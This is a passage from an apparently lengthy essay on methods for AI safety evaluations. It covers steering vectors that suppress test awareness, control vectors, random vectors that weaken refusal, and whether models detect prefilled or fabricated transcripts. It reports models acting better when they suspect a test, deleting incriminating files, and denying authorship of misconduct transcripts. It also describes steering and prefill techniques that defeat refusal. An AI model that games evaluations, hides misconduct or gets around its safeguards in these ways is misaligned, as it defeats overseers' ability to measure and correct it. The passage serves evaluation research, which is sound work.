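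Evaluators can check a proposed limit against text attacks known to work by recording the activations these attacks produce and measuring their distance from ordinary states, as they do for the edits. If the limit would exclude half of the successful attacks, it is too strict for a search meant to find others like them. This check covers only known attacks, so it makes sense to also report harm rates at several limits.

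A wider radius includes more rare natural states, but also more states that no input would produce, and we can't tell the two apart by distance alone. A narrow radius doesn't make an edited state reachable by a prompt either, since the theorems from Mishra and colleagues also cover tiny edits. But if the model behaves harmfully very close to a natural state, that is a good reason to search for a prompt that causes the same behavior.

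## Steering against test awareness and the controls it needs

Most steering takes a model further from the states it reaches in ordinary use, but some evaluators steer to make a test more realistic. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may lead the model to behave better than it would with real users. These evaluators therefore try to suppress the activations that carry this recognition.

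The steered state is still almost certainly one that no prompt produces. To justify using it, the evaluator has to argue that steering brings the model closer to its deployment state in the way that matters, without changing anything else that affects the behaviour being tested.

### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried steering against test awareness before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and described the results in the model's system card. The main test used 100 honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of them and never took the harmful action.

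Anthropic suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time. Four were each the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic's labels for the ten included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of the ten had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed.

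Anthropic applied the steering at every token position. It chose the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't badly degrade the model's writing, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The effect on harmful actions varied much more across vectors and sets of scenarios.

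| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed | Harmful actions, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Research sabotage increased by only one or a few runs out of 50. If there were two harmful runs, both would fall in the steered group about 25% of the time even if steering had no effect. The honeypot result is harder to attribute to chance. If steering had no effect, all eight harmful runs would fall among the 100 steered runs rather than the 100 unsteered ones only about 0.3% of the time. Correcting for the choice of the best of 14 vectors raises this to just under 5%.

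Anthropic also steered the model during longer audits, in which another AI model set up a situation and played it out over many turns. Steering with two vectors, "Fake or suspicious content" and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Its average score for concerning behaviour never exceeded that of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

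Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training. This version mentioned tests less often before steering, and steering raised its rate of harmful actions, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that some of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in ways that didn't depend on it.

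### Two explanations for the extra harm

One explanation is that the steered rate is closer to the deployment rate, because test awareness no longer improves the model's behaviour. The other is that steering damaged the model's ability to recognise or refuse misuse, in which case the steered rate may be further from the deployment rate than the original rate was. Both could easily happen at once with "Fake or suspicious content", because suspicion can help a model notice a contrived test as well as a fraudulent request from a real user.

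Anthropic's transcripts support both explanations. In one, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, whereas the unsteered model usually did discuss this when it misbehaved in these scenarios. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made it take every natural action available without considering the ethics, or might simply have made its reasoning worse. In another transcript, the model trained a classifier on user data marked as off-limits and wrote that this violated the policy. It clearly recognised the violation, but steering could have weakened whatever normally makes it act on that recognition.

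Anthropic could not rule out that its vectors combined evaluation awareness with something that directly affects alignment, but thought this less likely because the prompts and feature labels did not refer to good or bad behaviour. It also sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version of the model without steering it. Activity in the four features that had grown during training weakly predicted which responses would be harmful, even among those that did not mention a test. Damage from steering can't explain this correlation, but the correlation doesn't show that the features caused the harmful responses.

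In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They worked with neurons, units inside each layer that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning, then held them at their average level from the rest of the reasoning. Holding 5,000 neurons reduced mentions of tests from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

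In QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, refusal of harmful requests fell too. Feng and colleagues checked whether this was because the reasoning no longer mentioned a test by looking at questions on which the model mentioned no test with or without the edit. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, a drop that removing mentions of a test could not have caused. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

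They then repeated the edit but left the model's refusal direction alone. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a layer's output, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the corrected change is:

Δ′ = Δ − (r̂ · Δ) r̂

One control removes the part of the steering change that lies along the refusal direction and keeps the rest. With this control, the model still rarely mentioned tests, but refusal partly recovered. On 440 questions with three runs each, Feng and colleagues attributed 48–57% of the fall in refusal to the part along the refusal direction and at most 4–10% to the drop in mentions of tests. The remaining 39–47% came from other internal changes, including any loss of test awareness that the model had not put into words.

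An evaluator cannot assume that the 48–57% is damage and the rest is the true effect of awareness. These neurons may push the model towards refusal only when it recognises a test, in which case an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves in deployment should remove the push. But if the neurons push towards refusal whenever a request is harmful, removing the push disables a safeguard that the model would still have in deployment. Feng and colleagues used only benchmark requests, so they could not distinguish these two possibilities.

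On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, holding 1,000 neurons substantially reduced mentions of tests but left refusal almost unchanged. As Feng and colleagues held more neurons, mentions stayed near zero and refusal kept falling. The loss of stated awareness is unlikely to explain this further fall, because mentions had almost no room left to drop.

### An experiment that would separate them

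An evaluator can separate the two explanations by applying the same steering to requests that the model already treats as real. The model has little test awareness to suppress on those requests, so any increase in harm must come from another effect of the steering. The evaluator needs two sets of equally harmful requests, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and runs both with and without steering. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts on its own.

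| Explanation | Test-like, unsteered | Test-like, steered | Real-looking, unsteered | Real-looking, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only suppresses awareness | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Steering only weakens refusal | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

An evaluator who ran only the test-like requests would get the same result in both cases. The real-looking requests show that the steered rate of 10% accurately estimates deployment behaviour in the first row but is five times too high in the second.

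The real-looking requests could come from replayed user conversations, which models seldom take for tests. Replayed conversations measure deployment behaviour more directly than steering does, but steering is still useful because nobody has records of an AI agent sabotaging its company in most of the ways that evaluators worry about. If a vector has no harmful effect on ordinary requests that the model takes to be real, evaluators have more reason to trust it on scenarios that exist only as tests.

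Researchers can also train a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model on documents that described it as having a harmless habit of adding type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act more as if it were deployed, even when the prompt still contained signs of a test, which shows that steering against awareness can work as intended.

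However, type hints have nothing to do with refusal, so a vector that also damaged refusal could pass this check. A useful second control would be a model trained to recognise tests but to refuse equally often whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If steering made that model comply with more harmful requests, the vector would be damaging refusal itself. Asking the steered model to sort requests into harmful and harmless ones would take less work, but it could miss the problem in the user-data transcript, in which the model knew it was breaking the rules and did so anyway.

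### A vector about bookshelves

In 2026, UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released that February. The most detailed account of the study's design is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. This is an AI-generated news summary that describes the results without giving any rates, so its details deserve some caution.

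The team used a scenario in which an AI agent has an opportunity to commit blackmail. It steered at every layer at once, following the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and monitored the model's performance on mathematics and tool use. Besides the awareness vectors, it tested vectors built from sentences unrelated to evaluation or ethics. One of these vectors came from a pair of sentences about a woman placing a book on a shelf, the bottom shelf in one sentence and the top shelf in the other.

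According to Smith, the bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an awareness vector did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf, it often wrote that it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone.

Anthropic argued that its vectors probably did not affect alignment directly because their prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. This result weakens that argument, since the bookshelf sentences did not mention good or bad behaviour either. A fall in mentions of tests also doesn't confirm that an evaluator has found the awareness direction, because the bookshelf vector changed those mentions too.

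As controls for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed ten random features on the honeypots and recorded no harmful actions. This is good evidence that steering at that strength was not enough by itself to cause them. But the random features had the same length as the other sparse-autoencoder features, while Anthropic left the four contrast vectors at their various natural lengths. The controls therefore did not match those four vectors in strength or in how they were made, and Anthropic lacked a control like the bookshelf vector.

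Each of Anthropic's four contrast vectors came from a single pair of sentences, so each also keeps all of its pair's accidental differences. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this effect for a vector related to concealing instructions. In MiniMax-M2.5, vectors built from five random pairs had a median cosine of 0.79 with the vector built from all the pairs (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). About 37% of a typical five-pair vector's squared length therefore lay in other directions. With 40 pairs, the cosine rose to 0.98.

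If all the contrastive pairs share an unintended difference, adding more pairs would not remove it from the vector. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator, so both sides of each pair described an evaluation. Steering a Qwen model towards the automated grader made it more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering it towards the human evaluator made it less misaligned. In the blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement from steering towards the automated grader. A commenter on the post suggested that Qwen might associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. If so, the vector would affect alignment regardless of who the model believed was grading it.

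The GLM-5 team also tried vectors that changed the model's belief about the evaluation's purpose, for example from testing safety to testing capability. In preliminary results, these seemed to work at least as well as vectors against test awareness. The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real evaluation gaming. That seems reasonable, but the bookshelf result makes it hard to tell how much of any particular increase comes from gaming.

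### Random and harmless vectors can stop a model refusing

Similar results exist for models other than GLM-5. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) steered several open-weight models with random vectors and gave them 100 harmful requests, none of which the models answered without steering. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4.6% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 3.8%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the result.

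The random vectors were large, at 75% of the length of a typical activation in the Llama model and 50% in the Qwen model. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the random changes that had little effect on the models were only 6% of the length of a typical activation. Even so, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. An evaluator who relied on that score to detect damage would have missed the loss of refusal.

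Korznikov and colleagues then steered the Llama model with 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, and again it complied with 4.6% of requests on average. 817 of the features made the model comply with at least one request, and 353 with at least five. The most effective feature, which was about modal verbs such as "might" and "could", made it comply with 35.

Vectors built from contrasting texts also varied widely. *Rogue Scalpel*, a co-author's post about the study, reports results for vectors meant to make the Llama model use a particular language. The Russian vector led to compliance with 12.4% of harmful requests and the Arabic one with 0.9%. An evaluator who used only one unrelated concept as a control would conclude that steering was almost harmless if that concept was Arabic, but harmful if it was Russian.

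*Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same kind of side effect with vectors that a developer might use to improve a product. One vector made models more compliant with ordinary requests, and another made them answer in JSON. Both made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the JSON vector had a smaller effect. The compliance vector also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. An evaluator would expect this shift if steering had damaged a model's recognition of misuse, and a vector against test awareness could do the same.

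Overlap with the refusal direction may explain some of these side effects, and the evaluator can remove it as Feng and colleagues did. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links the problem to this overlap. In one of its examples, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "Self-Awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. But Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the features that did harm in their experiments. Removing the overlap is therefore worth doing, but a vector without it can still weaken refusal in other ways.

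### Which control rules out what

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and positions | Any push of that strength would have the same effect | Vectors built from text may have effects that random ones lack |
| Vectors for unrelated concepts, built in the same way | The effect comes from the way the vector was built | The awareness vector may also carry something that affects refusal |
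| The same vector with the opposite sign | The model is simply breaking down, which should cause harm in both directions | The vector may encode something other than awareness |
| A range of strengths | The result depends on one lucky setting | The effect may grow steadily because refusal is weakening |
| Capability checks | The model has become less capable in general | Refusal may fail while everything else works |
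| The same steering on requests that the model treats as real | Steering causes the harm without suppressing awareness | The vector may behave differently in scenarios that exist only as tests |

No single control is enough. The bookshelf vector, for example, would easily have passed the opposite-sign check because its two directions had opposite effects. The check is still useful because it can reveal when steering simply disrupts the model, and because reversing a vector that suppresses test awareness should make the model mention tests more often. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered in both directions to make this kind of comparison.

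For the strengths, it helps to express each edit as a share of the activation's own length, as *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* does:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, so an edit at α = 0.1 is always 10% as long as the activation, and controls at the same α make equally large edits. Evaluators should report results at every strength tested, because the GLM-5 results did not always rise or fall steadily with strength. If mentions of tests disappear at a low strength and harm appears only at a much higher one, the pattern resembles the one for refusal in QwQ-32B, and lost test awareness is less likely to have caused the harm.

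The number of controls also matters. If an evaluator tests one awareness vector against ten random ones, and the awareness vector is no different from the rest, it still has a one in 11 chance (about 9%) of doing the most harm. Reducing that chance to 5% or less takes at least 19 controls. The comparison is even weaker if the evaluator chose the best of several awareness vectors.

Comparing groups of vectors can yield more information from the same number of runs. Suppose seven of Anthropic's 14 vectors had caused some harm and none of the ten controls had. If harm were unrelated to which group a vector belonged to, all seven would fall among the 14 only about 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the vectors as independent, and several of Anthropic's were about fiction or simulation and probably resembled one another.

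The controls should apply to the measure of awareness as well as to the harm. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier to detect unstated test awareness from QwQ-32B's activations and applied it to prompts before the model began reasoning. Holding 30,000 awareness neurons lowered the classifier's score by 1.98, but holding the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much. On AgentHarm, ordinary steering against awareness reduced refusal but only weakly reduced mentions of tests, so suppressed awareness is a poor explanation for the drop in refusal.

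If an awareness vector raises harm no more than its controls do, the evaluator can still report that the model's good behaviour is fragile under steering, but shouldn't present the steered rate as an estimate of deployment behaviour. A steered rate of zero isn't very reassuring either, unless the model was aware of the test to begin with and the steering clearly reduced that awareness. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of the financial-crime scenarios, so there was less awareness to suppress. A model might also react to the steering itself, since *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that models can learn to detect it through fine-tuning.

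## Checking whether the model notices the intervention

Suppose an evaluator fabricates a log in which an agent has started copying its own weights to an outside server, then asks a model to take the next step, and the model stops. It may have stopped because it wouldn't steal weights, or because the log didn't read like its own work. In the second case, it might still carry on with a theft it had really begun. The model's behavior in the test is the same either way, so the evaluator needs separate evidence of whether the model noticed the fabrication.

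Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell inserted or edited assistant text from text it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues measured it in several settings.

### Why the main test uses harmless preferences

Harmful text is a poor choice for measuring prefill awareness, because a model may refuse to continue it without noticing that someone else wrote it. Strong political opinions cause a similar problem, since a model may reject them only because they don't fit the character its developer trained it to have.

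Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial choices, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions and removed near-duplicates, which left about 1,500. For each model, they asked every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions the model answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Opus 4.5, and eight models had enough for the study.

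They then inserted text in the three positions from the games example: the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. The text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. For the main results, the tested model had written the text itself, under instructions to take a given side. Those instructions made the text off-policy, but its style was probably close to the model's own.

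Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking the model, after it had finished, whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text.

Opus 4.5 flagged none of its own untampered responses, so false alarms don't explain its 9–35% detection rate on opposing prefills. Some other models raised a few false alarms. The highest rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on inserted reasoning.

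### Noticing the text and resisting it

The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to text that opposed its preferences.

| Inserted text | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In about four out of five cases where Opus 4.5 flagged the opening of an answer, it had already followed that opening. With a fabricated earlier reply, Opus 4.5 much more often returned to its usual choice without flagging anything. Across all models and positions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

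Resistance depended mainly on which side the text took. In all eight models, the odds of resistance were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference. Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions it had answered more consistently, while its detection rate stayed about the same. Much of this resistance may therefore be the model sticking to a firm preference, which is the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure in a safety test. Resistance alone doesn't show that the model has noticed the intervention.

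A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the trivial choices with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking and deception. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of inserted text it flagged and the share of its own text it accepted) fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called the inserted text its own mistake. A model can therefore reject an unsafe start most of the time without detecting that someone else wrote it.

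The detection figures are also harder to interpret because the follow-up question came after the model's reply, so the model could use that reply as evidence. In one case, the inserted reasoning favoured saltwater, but Opus 4.5 answered "freshwater" and later cited the contradiction as a sign of tampering. It gave this kind of reason in half of the cases where it flagged a fabricated earlier reply. In these cases, the model may have resisted first and only afterwards worked out that something was wrong, so awareness would not have influenced its answer.

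### From 34% to 95%

Wang and colleagues regard their detection rates as lower bounds. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the tampered reasoning under the strongest elicitation they tried. Letting it reason before it judged opposing text of this kind raised its balanced accuracy to 96%, so it must have flagged at most 8% of its untampered responses.

Asking the model whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks, lowered its accuracy in every condition. A system-prompt warning about prefills raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made the model abandon some of its own answers. In the earlier-reply condition, it departed from an untampered reply in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

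The 95% shows what the model can work out when told what to look for, not how often recognition changes its behaviour in a test without that hint.

The reasoning condition was also partly artificial. Closed models don't accept a prefill in their hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the reasoning in the visible answer, after a tag that marks it as thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such text, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually referring to this tag. The tag can't fully explain why the model flagged the text, because it also appears in the untampered responses that Wang and colleagues print for this condition. It is still unclear how often the model would detect text inserted in its real hidden reasoning.

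### Disowning a record of misconduct

The misalignment-continuation test is closer to what safety evaluators do. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents steal weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their realism over repeated rounds of revision. The researchers cut each transcript just before a harmful message in its last quarter and had the tested model write the next message. Sonnet 4 then judged whether that message continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

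Newer models usually did better. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Models admitted the earlier wrongdoing less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of runs, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

To pass this test consistently, a misaligned model would have to recognise fake misconduct reliably and never expose its own real misconduct by accident. Wang and colleagues designed the test partly on the assumption that this is hard. They then asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts.

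That figure has no control. Wang and colleagues had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had committed such serious misconduct, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown real transcripts of its own misconduct. If it disowned 80% of those, its balanced accuracy would be (88% + 20%) / 2 = 54%, and the 88% would mostly reflect a tendency to deny bad behaviour.

The closest available comparison somewhat supports this doubt. Wang and colleagues also had models do harmless versions of the same tasks, then asked a similarly worded question about who had written the transcripts. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing. The comparison isn't exact, because different software produced the harmless transcripts, but it suggests that the misconduct itself, or something about how Gemini wrote it, caused many of the denials.

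### Cues that have nothing to do with authorship

Models judged both their own work and other models' work in three sets of ordinary transcripts: the harmless tasks, chats, and coding tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the six models under three wordings of the question.

| Model and transcripts | Asked whether text was inserted | Asked without mention of insertion | Told how insertion works |
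|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.5, agent tasks | 50.0% | 49.8% | 73.2% |
| Opus 4.5, chats | 52.3% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2, agent tasks | 73.0% | 49.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74.0% | 53.5% | 72.9% |

A model with a general ability to recognise its own writing should not do well on coding and badly on chats, or the reverse. These results fit better with models picking up whatever clues a particular set of transcripts contains.

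Wang and colleagues found one such clue in Inspect, the evaluation software they used. When Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it could append a tag with a coded message identifier to each one. The tested model received the tag, but the transcript viewer didn't show it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on chats. The shift on coding tasks was 8.5 points in the other direction, but that was only four of 47 runs.

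Some models also showed a success bias: they were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that passed its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Testing it only on other models' work would have made it look excellent at detecting transcripts it hadn't written.

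Style affects detection most for the Claude models. When another model rewrote the inserted text from the preference test without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. (A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%.) Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate didn't change. Rewriting had almost no overall effect on resistance once Wang and colleagues accounted for which side the text took.

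### Models seldom speak up

Most safety tests don't include a question about who wrote the model's earlier messages, so it also matters whether the model mentions it unprompted. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. They gave the same conversations to 14 models, sometimes asking about tampering and sometimes just asking for more help with the task.

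When asked, Opus 4.6 was best at spotting replaced turns, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. It hadn't written the original turns either, so this result shows that it can spot a turn that doesn't match its surroundings, which is easier than recognising its own writing.

When Wang and colleagues only asked for more help, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. They inserted an irrelevant passage about a programming tool into one conversation about how to cope with a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when it only had to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and went on discussing the user's distress. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues on the same line of work, likewise describes the ability to notice tampering as inconsistent,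 shallow and rarely spontaneous.

An evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks about tampering will therefore miss most of the cases where the model would report it if asked directly. But if the model doesn't mention the tampering and carries on as normal, that is weak evidence that noticing it matters, since the model may not be using what it could report.

### Open models that claim the attacker's words

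Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that models were much worse at recognizing the intervention. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They forced each model to begin a compliant answer, let it continue, and then asked either whether it had meant to say that or whether anyone had tampered with its response.

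On requests where the prefill had changed the model's behaviour, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated a recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | no prefill) − P(claim | prefill)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

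A large gap is still not good evidence that a model recognises inserted text. When a prefill turns a refusal into a harmful answer, the gap compares the model's claims about the refusal with its claims about the harmful answer. A model that cannot tell which text it wrote could still produce a large gap by claiming refusals as its own and denying that it wrote harmful answers.

Other results in the study suggest that this accounts for much of the gap. Removing the refusal direction from the weights brought the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six models Nguyen and colleagues edited, although removing random directions also narrowed it in some of them. With harmless, off-topic prefills of the same length, the gap was within a point of zero for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 22 and 42 points with harmful prefills. The gap for the two Gemma models was at least as large as with harmful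 prefills, so they must have responded to something besides harm.

On the question about tampering, Qwen models with 8 billion or more parameters denied it nearly every time, whether or not it had occurred. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B showed some recognition, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

Experiments from 2025 also found little awareness of edited reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B solved mathematics problems after a warning that someone might have changed their reasoning. The models detected even large edits, such as the deletion of many words, in fewer than half of the runs. When the experimenters replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering 42.2% of the time and GPT-OSS only 1.4%. Reasoning often contains repetition and false starts, so a model may have little reason to conclude that someone else wrote an odd sentence.

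### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different models. In their main test, Wang and colleagues also found almost no detection in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. When they had another model rewrite the inserted text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of it, Qwen3-coder 0.1% and DeepSeek V3 none. The two 2026 studies therefore largely agree on how the open models respond when researchers ask them about tampering.

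A denial may also reflect how a model tends to answer rather than what it can detect. A model trained to stand by its answers might say "me" even if its activations distinguish inserted text from its own. An evaluator with access to the weights could check this by training a classifier on the activations, as Feng and colleagues did for unstated test awareness.

Detection also depends on the content of the edit. In the 2025 experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to object when an edit contradicted its instructions. When told to act as an evil medical assistant, it flagged an inserted thought about patient safety in 38% of runs, with false alarms in 2%. The models in these studies might also have detected more edits if the questions had explained prefilling in detail, as the questions for Opus 4.5 did. A detection rate from one study can't replace a measurement on the model and transcripts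 an evaluator is using.

### Noticing and resisting a steering vector

A steering vector leaves no odd wording in the context, at least until the model starts to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added representations of known concepts to models' activations and examined what the models reported about their own states. The models could sometimes detect an added concept and name it correctly, but Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable and that they still usually fail.

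Training can make detection far more reliable. After the fine-tuning in *Steering Awareness*, the best of seven models detected 95.5% of injected vectors and identified 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on unedited runs. These results show what a model could learn with training, so they don't measure how well models on the market already detect injected vectors. Rivera and Africa expected detection to help the models resist steering, but the trained models were more susceptible to it than the originals.

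Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with text. They trained nine models to answer better when asked whether they had meant their own responses. This worked in every model with 8 billion or more parameters, but it made most models more likely to comply with harmful requests after a prefill, by up to 28.6 percentage points. It did not improve their answers to the question about tampering. So an evaluator can't infer that a model's measured harm rate is too low just because the model detects interventions.

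Models can also resist steering without a question prompting them to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes some models that, after being steered off topic, interrupted themselves with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B did this openly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that seem to contribute, since switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

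At 3.8%, these restarts would barely change most steered harm rates. They could matter more in a model that restarts more often, and could also weaken steering that an evaluator uses to suppress test awareness. When a steered model gives harmful details and then corrects itself, the evaluator should record both, because a judge that scores only the end of the answer would miss the harm.

### Checks to run

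The evaluator can start by asking the model, after each run, whether someone else wrote part of its transcript. Asking on a copy of the finished run keeps the question from affecting the scored behaviour. The evaluator should also ask on a copy that stops where the inserted text ends, so that the model can't use its own later reply as a clue. The question needs at least two wordings, one that doesn't mention insertion and one that explains it, because the answers can differ widely.

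Testers should ask the same questions in untampered control runs, which must match the test runs in everything except who wrote the text. In the 2025 experiments, DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 0.1% of unedited runs on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but in 20% of unedited runs where the prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Inserting a sentence in the latter case raised the rate by about 10 points, to about 30%. Comparing the edited runs with the ordinary baseline would therefore have overstated the edit's effect about threefold.

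For serious misconduct, the evaluator may have no transcript written by the tested model. The evaluator can partly make up for this by showing the model harmless versions of the transcripts, some written by the model and some by others. This tests whether the model can tell which transcripts it wrote in that format, but not whether it is more likely to disown its own work when that work contains misconduct.

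Style is easier to fix. Wang and colleagues gave the model writing the inserted text five of the tested model's ordinary responses to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answer openings, and from 9% to 0% for earlier replies, though its resistance fell by less. Evaluators should avoid having a different model paraphrase the text, since that made Claude models much more likely to detect it. They also need to read the raw requests that reach the model, not just the transcript viewer, to find hidden artefacts such as the Inspect tags.

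The report should then give detection and resistance separately, along with the harm rates in flagged and unflagged runs. Suppose a model continues the misconduct in 6% of all runs, but never in those where it recognises the text. If it recognises 35% of the transcripts, the rate in the remaining runs is 6% / 0.65, or about 9%. If it recognises 88%, the rate is 6% / 0.12, or 50%. If flagged and unflagged runs have similar harm rates, recognition probably made little difference, and the 6% needs no such correction.

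## Starting from recorded conversations and incidents

An evaluator can take a starting state from a recorded user conversation or an agent's log and let the model continue from there. These records contain the repetition, typing errors and dead ends that invented transcripts tend to lack.

If evaluators draw records at random from real use, the share of runs that end in harm estimates the sum of P(s) × P(harm | s) over all starting states s. Testing a record chosen because something went wrong in it estimates only P(harm | s) for that record's starting state.

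### Replaying ordinary conversations

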